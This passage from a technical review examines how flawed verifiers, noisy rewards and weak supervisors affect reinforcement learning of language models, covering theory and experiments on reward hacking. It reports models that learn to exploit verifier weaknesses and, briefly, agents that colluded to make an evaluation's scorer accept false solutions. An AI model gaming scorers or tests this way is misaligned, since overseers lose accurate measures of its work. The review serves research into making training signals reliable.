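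Most of the improvement came from the generated inputs. On the hardest problems, only 8 percent of the smallest model's programs that passed the directly written inputs were correct. Adding the large random inputs raised this to 48 percent, and adding the adversarial ones raised it to 56 percent. The tests still accepted 95 percent of correct programs. Part of the gain came from catching slow programs. Among incorrect programs, 30 percent of those written by models failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 15 percent of those written by people.

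He and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 problems, once with the TACO tests and once with HardTests. Given ten attempts at each of 105 new problems, the model solved 59 before this training, 60 after training with the TACO tests and 68 after training with HardTests. With a single attempt, the scores were 38.5, 37.0 and 39.4 percent, differences of only one to three problems. The ten-attempt results are good evidence that the better tests helped, but the single-attempt results are too close to show that the weaker tests did harm.

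Even a complete set of tests can leave out something people care about. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build programs and then repeatedly extend their own code to meet new requirements. The code became more repetitive in about three quarters of the runs, and in a similar share more of its complexity became concentrated in a few large functions. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source projects. Tests of a program's behaviour give a tidy program and a tangled one the same score, although the tangled one will be harder to extend. The newest models tested were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later models may do better, but tests of behaviour still won't measure how tidy their code is.

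A more accurate verifier cannot make up for criteria that fail to capture what makes an answer good. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a strong judge scored answers against a written list of criteria. A weak judge became more error-prone during training, but the strong one did not. Yet other judges, comparing answers without the list, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. The problem was the criteria, which the strong judge had applied well.

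### Tasks that no one can solve

A task that a model never solves may be faulty, even if it looks like the harder task the model needs. The Qwen Team builds coding tasks from real changes to software projects, pairing a description of each problem with tests taken from the change that fixed it. Some descriptions are only a few words long or refer to private discussions that the model cannot read. Some tests check behaviour unrelated to the description or require the code to reproduce a typing error from the original fix, so a model can understand the problem perfectly and still fail.

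To find these tasks, the team built a judge that inspects the task rather than the answer. The judge is an agent that can read the project's files and run commands. It checks whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match the description. The team compared several versions of the judge with human assessments using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The versions scored 91 to 95 on clarity but 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched. The judge did best at matching tests to descriptions when it could see the original fix, because it had to work out from the source code what the tests covered.

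The team then sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. The team concludes that a low solve rate reflects a task's quality as well as its difficulty. A model trained on the filtered tasks with reinforcement learning did better on two of three standard tests of software repair and about the same on the third.

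This problem should grow as models improve. Suppose 10 percent of the tasks in a collection are impossible because they are faulty. If a model solves half of the sound tasks, 18 percent of its unsolved tasks are faulty. If it solves 95 percent of the sound tasks, 69 percent of its unsolved tasks are faulty. A trainer who looks for harder tasks among a strong model's failures will mostly find broken ones, unless someone repairs or removes them. Faults are also common in other collections. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems, and in 62 percent of a sample of database-query tasks.

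### Robustness and cost

Researchers usually measure a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but the generator's answers change as it trains. A verifier with a rare weakness may score well on the fixed set and fail once the generator starts producing answers that exploit it. Huang and colleagues saw this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Training raised the share of right answers it recovered from 49 to 62 percent, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. But a generator trained against the improved verifier learned to get wrong answers accepted, while one trained against the original version did not.

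Rechecking only the rejections makes sense for a strong generator, because most of the rule-based checker's mistakes are correct answers it rejects. The trained generator averaged 57.3 percent on six mathematics tests with the original version as the second verifier, and 55.0 percent with the rule-based checker alone. The second verifier added 25.7 percent to the training time.

Most of a test suite's cost comes from writing it, and that cost is spread over every program the suite checks. The whole of HardTests cost roughly $6,000, at $0.23 per problem. A model judge or a human checker, by contrast, adds a cost for each answer. Thinking Machines Lab's training run on competition mathematics produced 320,000 rollouts. If a person spent five minutes on each, checking them would take about 13 years of full-time work. Even the most accurate verifier available can be too slow to use. He and colleagues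 treated the verdicts of the contest sites' own judging systems as correct, but submitting every rollout to those sites would have taken far too long for reinforcement learning.

The best verifier also depends on its use. A judge that only selects good examples for imitation can reject some good ones with little harm, as long as enough remain. Reinforcement learning needs a judge that ranks answers consistently and spreads out their scores. The Qwen Team compared judges of entire software projects and found that a judge that is better at ranking is not always better at selecting. Qwen 3.7 Plus identified the best of up to four projects in 67 percent of tasks, compared with 55 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the projects that each judge rated at least 8 out of 10 did about equally well on hidden tests, with average scores of 0.595 and 0.611.

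When examples are plentiful, a developer can sometimes make up for not having a judge by using more data and computation. The team trained a model to imitate 9,139 projects that a judge had rated at least 8, and its score on a set of project-writing tasks rose from 11.4 to 23.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen projects raised the score to 21.6, so the judge's selection helped. But training for longer on all 19,050 projects, without the judge, raised it to 24.8.

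## Learning from noisy verifiers and weak supervisors

The main objection to premise 3 is that a strong model can learn well from a poor training signal, such as a faulty verifier's. The signal's errors may average out, or the model may already have enough knowledge to compensate for them.

### Why random errors need not mislead

Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and its mistakes depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. The expected reward is then t for a right answer and f for a wrong one. If the generator is right with probability r, the average reward is rt + (1 − r)f. Subtracting this average, as the group-relative formula does, leaves

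right answers: (1 − r)(t − f)

wrong answers: −r(t − f)

For a perfect verifier, t − f is 1. Random errors shrink both quantities by the same factor, but right answers still receive above-average reward on average as long as t exceeds f. If t equals f, the average reward is the same for right and wrong answers, and if t is smaller than f, training favours wrong answers.

Suppose a generator is right a quarter of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). On average, right answers then score 0.525 above the mean and wrong ones 0.175 below it, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 under a perfect verifier. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.08 and −0.36 instead of 1.73 and −0.58, so the update is weaker but points in the same direction.

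Even quite poor verifiers pass this test. The language model that made many errors as a verifier on MATH-500 still has a t − f of 0.50.

Verifier errors make the estimate of the update direction noisier. If the generator is right half the time and both kinds of error are equally common, the useful part of the update is multiplied by t − f, while the random variation between rollouts stays the same. Estimating the direction equally well then takes about 1/(t − f)² times as many rollouts, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10 percent, 6.3 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent.

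### Whether noise changes only the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this argument into a theory of a whole training run. In its simplest form, the share of wrong answers p changes at the rate

dp/dτ = −η × (t − f)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

where τ is training time, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. While t exceeds f, p falls towards zero whatever the error rates, so noise affects how fast the generator learns and leaves the end point alone. The exception is a generator that never produces a right answer, which has nothing to build on.

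To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of new problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False positives | False negatives | t − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
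| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The claim about the end point is less secure than the one about the change of direction at zero, because the runs stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind. Even in theory, the end-point claim does not hold when training penalizes a model for moving away from its starting version, as many methods do. The final accuracy then depends on t − f.

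In an ICML workshop paper, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computation closes the gap in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, varying the verifier's false positive and false negative rates from 0 to 50 percent each and using 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. They ran each model once on each of the 108 combinations. Going from 8 to 32 rollouts raised the larger model's accuracy by about 7 points, but it was still less accurate with noisy verifiers than with an accurate one. They conclude that computation cannot replace verifier quality, and that false negatives do more harm than false positives.

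The first conclusion is too strong. The equation that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the results adds the same number of points for extra rollouts at every error rate, so it could not have shown the gap narrowing. In a further test with equal rates of both errors, the larger model did better with 64 rollouts and 30 percent errors than with 4 rollouts and none. The smaller model did so even at 40 percent. By the estimate above, matching 4 clean rollouts should take about 25 rollouts at 30 percent and 100 at 40 percent, so the extra rollouts made up for at least as much noise as one would expect. The runs also lasted a single pass and included the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a lasting gap does not contradict the theory. The gap does show that noise can reduce accuracy with an ordinary amount of training.

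The second conclusion has even weaker support. The equation fitted to the larger model's final accuracy predicts that a 30 percent false positive rate alone would raise accuracy by 8.5 points over a perfect verifier, and that a 30 percent false negative rate alone would raise it by 7.8. Neither gain is plausible, and they differ by only 0.7 points. The smaller model's equation predicts that false positives do more harm, lowering accuracy by 14 points at a rate of 50 percent, compared with 10 points for false negatives.

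In the theory, which error is worse depends on how often the generator is right. The generator in the Python experiment is right 13 percent of the time. If a verifier with t − f = 0.3 makes only false negatives, it accepts 4 percent of that generator's answers, and σ is 0.19. If it makes only false positives, it accepts 74 percent, and σ is 0.44. The update is proportional to (t − f)/σ, so it is less than half as large with false positives. For a generator that is right 87 percent of the time, the two values of σ swap. This would explain why Rad and colleagues found false positives worse, and it suggests that false negatives matter more as generators improve.

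How errors are distributed within a group of rollouts also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on basic Python problems. When they flipped every verdict in a random 20 percent of groups, the final score was within a point of clean training, although a loss of up to 2.9 points is within the margin of error. Flipping 10 percent of verdicts on individual rollouts lowered the score by about 2 points, while flipping every verdict in 10 percent of groups barely lowered it.

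The group-relative formula suggests a reason. If the verifier flips every reward in a group, that group's update is reversed, but the updates from the unflipped majority of groups outweigh it. A group of eight right answers produces no update, even if the verifier flips all eight rewards, because the rewards are still equal. But if the verifier wrongly rejects only one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and the model makes a large update away from a right answer. A stronger generator produces more groups in which every answer is right, so this error can occur more often.

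Models' tolerance for noisy rewards also varies more than the theory allows. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered a Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent, while a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30 percent were flipped.

These experiments all kept the error rates fixed, but a real verifier's error rates may change during training. Gupta and Joshi report that in a study by Zhou and colleagues, the share of wrong answers that one verifier caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the generator got stronger. If that verifier accepted 90 percent of right answers throughout, its t − f would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The direction of learning would stay the same, but estimating it would take nearly 70 times as many rollouts. Premise 3 can therefore hold in practice even if the generator never learns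 to exploit anything.

### Random rewards

When t equals f, a generator should learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by giving each answer a 50 percent chance of being rewarded, whether or not it was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, still improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, from a starting score of 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers instead raised its score by 29.1 points.

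Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, so the explanation had to lie partly in the Qwen model. Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model wrote Python code, which it could not run, in 65 percent of its answers. It was right in 61 percent of those answers and 35 percent of the others. After training on random rewards, more than 90 percent of its answers contained code. Before this training, making the model start every answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points.

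Shao and colleagues attribute the change of habit to clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability relative to its current value. With a limit of 20 percent, a token can go from 0.5 to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Even random rewards would, on average, favour whatever the model already tends to write. Without clipping, the runs' results rose or fell by chance.

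Others dispute this. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful signal, and they report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models as well. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning the test problems were in the model's pretraining text. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. They also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on uncontaminated problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorized shortcuts.

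The starting score is another weakness in the evidence. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat an alternative that requires no training, such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, the weak and random rewards in the original study changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The February 2026 version of that study includes a warning that gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

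The original study also reported a gain of 24.1 points from training on wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those answers and removed 16.4 percent of them, mostly because they were right. The same model, trained on the remaining answers, scored 9 points below one trained on correct answers and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training with random numbers as the answer key made the model worse than it was before training. A random answer key does more harm than a random reward because right answers never match it and wrong ones occasionally do, so t − f is negative on every problem.

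The mechanism remains unsettled, but random rewards are weak evidence against premise 3. They carry no information about mathematics, so any improvement came from abilities the model already had, much as in the experiments where training a handful of parameters was enough.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The derivation assumed that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts all right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, and that this 5 percent share a feature, such as a phrase. At the start, t − f is 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. Any answer with the phrase earns the full reward, right or wrong. As the generator uses the phrase more often, f climbs towards 1, and t − f, the difference that guided learning, falls towards 0.

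*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared the effects of random and patterned verifier errors on models learning to add and subtract decimals. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly delayed learning. Patterned false negatives usually did the same, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

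Patterned false positives were worse. A verifier that accepted answers close to the right number was accepting nearly everything by about step 50, and progress stopped. Egashira and colleagues then accepted only the half of that range on one side of the right number. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but gave worse results, apparently because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. Final accuracy was 64.3 percent when the word was associated with sound reasoning and 0.6 percent when it was associated with a bad way of calculating, compared with 85.6 percent for a perfect verifier.

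Real judges seem to make systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81 percent or less made a generator worse than before training, while those at 92 percent or more improved it. If an 81-percent judge erred randomly and equally in both directions, its t − f would be 0.62, and the generator should have improved.

The best comparison of different verifier flaws comes from a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used access-control rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features settled each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain the decisions, and its true score (from 0 to 1) was high if it cited the features that mattered and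 left out the rest. They trained the model with flawed verifiers while the program computed the true score of every attempt in the background.

Before training, the model's true score was 0.73. The middle column shows how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. Where the last column has two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used for training | Wrong preferences | True score after training |
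|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| One access rule missing | 2–4% | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Similar features merged | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Language-model judge | 9% | 0.87 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 4% | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 31% | 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| Credits relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 13% | 0.69 |
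| Credits any set of features that settles the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |

Verifiers that usually ranked explanations correctly did little or no harm, even when their scores were far off. The verifier that checked only the decision saturated almost at once, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The last two verifiers did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more and more of them. One of these verifiers gave an average score of 0.94 when the true score had fallen to 0.67.

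The rows for random errors show why it is risky to quote a safe error rate. With ten features per explanation, an error rate of 15 percent per feature corrupts about 80 percent of rollouts. According to the theory, the model should still have improved slowly, but it got worse. Unstable training may be part of the reason, since the same errors lowered the score to 0.08 when nothing limited the size of the updates.

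For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. A replication on different software and models gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The last verifier in the table also did less damage in the replication, between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of 0.22. Its effect on a Phi model bears directly on premise 3. It did no clear harm when the model started at 0.67 (a loss of 0.02), but the loss was 0.09 after extra preparation raised the same model's starting score to 0.76.

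### Supervisors weaker than the student

A weak supervisor is a noisy verifier whose mistakes come from a lack of ability. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

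(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 0.6. A student that merely copied its supervisor would score 0.

With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that reinforced its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 percent. It recovered far less when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. On chess puzzles, the recovered share fell as the student grew and the supervisor stayed the same, which is what we would expect from premise 3.

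A student can beat its supervisor when pretraining has already given it the concept behind the labels, because labels that are 70 percent right are then enough to identify that concept. But a student that applies the concept perfectly agrees with only 70 percent of the labels, while one that reproduces the supervisor's mistakes agrees with all of them. Longer training therefore pushes the student toward learning the mistakes too, provided they follow a pattern it can learn. Burns and colleagues saw students begin to overfit in this way.

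The paper acknowledges gaps in its analogy with human supervisors. Models are trained on large amounts of human writing, so they may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors. People also already discuss the test tasks in text, so GPT-4 may have learned the relevant skills more directly from pretraining than it would for tasks beyond human ability. The measure can also mislead. If the supervisor scores 78 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a one-point gain counts as recovering half of the gap.

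Later work examined when the effect should appear. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that the student gains more when it and its supervisor know different things. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable. This is a problem for using one strong model to supervise another, because errors that both make pass between them unnoticed.

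### Training on easy tasks to solve hard ones

When labels for hard tasks are poor, a developer can train on well-labelled easy tasks instead. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), using questions that ranged from primary-school science to university level. Models trained on the easy questions often did about as well on the hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Labels for hard questions also cost more and contain more errors, so collecting easy data could even be the better choice.

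Label quality can fall sharply as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 0.6 percent of right answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent in the hardest quarter. Such a verifier loses about half of its t − f on the hardest problems, which are the ones where a strong generator still has something to learn.

Verifiers can generalize from easy to hard as well. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a reward model on the easier levels of a collection of math problems. Using it to score solutions to the harder levels improved the generator on those levels too. Both approaches depend on hard problems being longer or trickier combinations of what the easy ones require. If a hard problem needs a technique that appears in no easy one, accurate labels on easy problems contain no information about that technique.

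### A few good labels or many poor ones

If errors are random, quantity can make up for quality at roughly the rate worked out earlier, so one correct label is worth about six labels with a 30 percent error rate, or 25 with a 40 percent error rate. A developer who can buy these noisier labels for a hundredth of the price should do so. Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a budget between cheap and good labels in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). The best choice was many cheap labels, a few good ones, or a mixture, depending on the budget and what the model already knew.

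This exchange rate does not hold when labels share a mistake, because collecting more of them repeats it. Zhu and Kang corrected the error-ridden sample of 600 database-query tasks mentioned earlier. Across five models, training on the original labels gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. In a separate mathematics test with half the labels wrong, several training methods meant to improve on the basic one did no better than it, and all scored more than 3 points below training on clean labels. Some of these methods were designed to cancel out noise, but they assume that the noise is random.

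A few good verdicts can still be useful if the poor ones are mostly harmless. Egashira and colleagues switched from a flawed verifier to a perfect one at regular intervals. When the flawed verifier had made learning stall, using the perfect one for one training step in ten was enough for learning to be only delayed. When the flawed verifier had made accuracy collapse, the perfect one had to score every second step. The models usually kept the behavior that the flawed verifier had wrongly rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

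### What a strong model can work out for itself

A model can do without outside labels if the right answers fit together better than the wrong ones. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues had models search for labels that were mutually consistent and predictable from one another, then trained the models on those labels. On several tasks, this matched training on correct labels. It failed for concepts that were not already prominent in the model, such as an arbitrary taste in poems. However capable the model, it would need labels to learn which taste the trainers have in mind.

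Majority voting is a simpler way for a model to supervise itself. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 92 percent of the rewards were correct at the start, even though only 37 percent of the majority answers were. This is possible because when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and so correctly receive no reward. Training this way raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

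Despite the 92 percent figure, rewarding the majority answer has a serious weakness. When the majority is wrong on a question, right answers never earn the reward, so t − f is negative and training makes the error more common. One study found that the majority was wrong on 26 percent of MATH-500 problems and 73 percent of problems from a harder competition. Another study found that every reward of this kind it examined eventually led to collapse in longer runs on large training sets. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps while the rewards kept rising.

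A strong model can therefore correct a supervisor's accidental errors and recover a concept it already has from very imperfect labels. It cannot discover a fact it has never encountered, choose between two standards that fit the labels equally well, or detect an error it shares with its supervisor. These require outside information, though perhaps not much. In another experiment in the survey, correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose the same number at random.

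## Whether stronger models exploit their verifiers more

Random verifier errors mostly slow learning, but a generator can also learn to seek out answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. *The Verification Horizon* treats such reward hacking as a special case of false positives. A coding agent has hacked the reward if it passes the tests by copying the published fix it found online, but not if its faulty program passes because no test covered an unusual input.

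Premise 3 requires that flawed verifiers harm stronger generators more than weaker ones, so showing that reward hacking exists is not enough to support it. If the harm were equal, developers would have a reason to improve a flawed verifier, but no reason to think that stronger generators need better verifiers than weaker generators do.

### Why optimizing a proxy can fail

A proxy can agree with people's wishes on nearly all answers and still be a poor target. Training favours the answers with the highest scores, and those are the answers whose scores are most likely to be inflated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest case, in which an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

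s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When quality and noise have equal variances, answers that score 3 have an average quality of 1.5. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. So this kind of noise can't explain why quality often rises during training and then falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

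In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to compression. A verifier reduces many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same mark, and training drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. They argue that this is why hacking gets worse as models get smarter. But smarter models also find valid proofs easier to produce, so the argument alone doesn't show whether they would fabricate proofs more or less often.

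### What the hackability theorem proves

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimize. Their answer concerns policies, which are complete rules for how to act in every situation. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which

J_proxy(π₁) > J_proxy(π₂) and J_true(π₁) < J_true(π₂)

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Moving from π₂ to π₁ would then raise the score and make the outcome worse.

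Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, but not if it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under this proxy and has a true value of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 and has a true value of 1. The proxy is now hackable because the robot has more policies to choose from.

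Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the available policies include some policy and every sufficiently small variation on it, and neither the true reward nor the proxy scores all the available policies equally. Then the proxy is hackable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because each of these sets also contains some policy and every sufficiently small variation on it.

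Finite sets of policies are an exception, because Skalse and colleagues prove that they allow an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward without being constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' average patterns of behaviour must not all lie on one line. The simplest case that fails this condition is a set of two policies with different true values. Any proxy that distinguishes them ranks them in either the same order as the true reward or the opposite order. Even where the exception holds, it helps trainers little, because the proof constructs the proxy by adjusting the true reward, which trainers don't have.

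The theorem shows that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies, but not that training will find it. It also counts harmless reversals, such as a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change but would earn no reward for it. This is weaker than the claim by the Qwen Team, which cites this work when it calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence of sustained optimization". Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

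The theorem doesn't cover the policies a language model can represent, because it applies to finite environments and policies that can vary freely in every situation. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are texts it might have to answer, so it can't adjust its response to each text independently. For infinite sets of policies without that freedom, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an interesting unhackable proxy and one that doesn't.

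The theorem includes no measure of a generator's strength, but the definition mildly supports premise 3. Adding policies to a set can create reversals but never remove them, so a stronger model that can do everything a weaker one can has at least as many ways to hack, though whether it uses them is an empirical question. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what trainers worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if fully optimizing it produces a policy worse than the one used as the starting point or comparison for training.

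### Ability, tendency and optimization

The claim that stronger models hack more conflates three factors that can change separately. The first is a model's ability to find and exploit a verifier's weaknesses. The second is how often it uses the exploits available to it, which depends on its earlier training and its instructions. The third is the amount of optimization, because more training steps or a search through more candidate answers will turn up more exploits even if the first two factors stay the same.

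Researchers can measure optimization by keeping the model and verifier fixed and varying the length of training. They can measure tendency by keeping the model and task fixed and changing only the instructions. Ability is harder to isolate, since a model that never hacks may be unable to or may not try. Most comparisons of weak and strong models vary at least two of these three factors at once.

### Experiments with generators of different sizes

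In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provided early evidence that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, responding to a pandemic, controlling a patient's blood sugar and playing an Atari game. They trained neural networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the true reward dropped for five of the nine flawed rewards, and for four of these it dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size.

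In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway smoothly, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute because the car on the ramp never arrived. Larger networks did not always do worse on the true goal. In an Atari task whose proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting much, they flew better and also scored more points in the game, which was the true reward.

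Pan and colleagues group model size, length of training, precision of control and quality of observations under "optimization power", so their summary doesn't separate ability from optimization. Some of their results do separate them. For example, one of the Atari proxies they list as harmless lowered the true reward when they trained an agent on it for longer. Tendency played no part in these experiments, because the networks learned only from the flawed reward and had no other way to discover what the designers wanted. A pretrained language model, by contrast, usually has a description of the task and some understanding of it.

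Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes and found no such effect. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human preferences, and much smaller reward models learned from its labels and served as proxies. Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters then optimized the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a generator's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed

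R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve rises to a peak of α²/4β at d = α/2β and then falls. If a better reward model halved β and left α unchanged, generators could go twice as far before the true reward fell, and the peak would be twice as high. Larger reward models did have a smaller β.

The larger generator started with better answers than the smaller one and gained less from optimization. But its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the start, and the gap between its proxy score and true reward was also almost the same. So for a given amount of optimization, the larger generator exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did.

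*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studied how this peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000 preference comparisons. The highest gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. Collecting more labels of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make a verifier withstand more optimization.

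Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge, which their own models could not do. By 2026 some agents were trying to do this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports, from an inquiry with METR, that OpenAI's agents worked together for days to make an evaluation's scorer accept false solutions.

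More recent experiments with ordinary training have partly confirmed the 2022 result. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three much stronger models served as the reference. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had begun to credit since the last check and calculated the share that all three reference models rejected. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, it also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

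The verifier's quality mattered much more than the generator's size. When the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checked the 7-billion-parameter generator's answers, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On a separate medical test, the generator trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with the reference models on 83 percent of criteria before training, so its accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its accuracy once a generator was trained against it.

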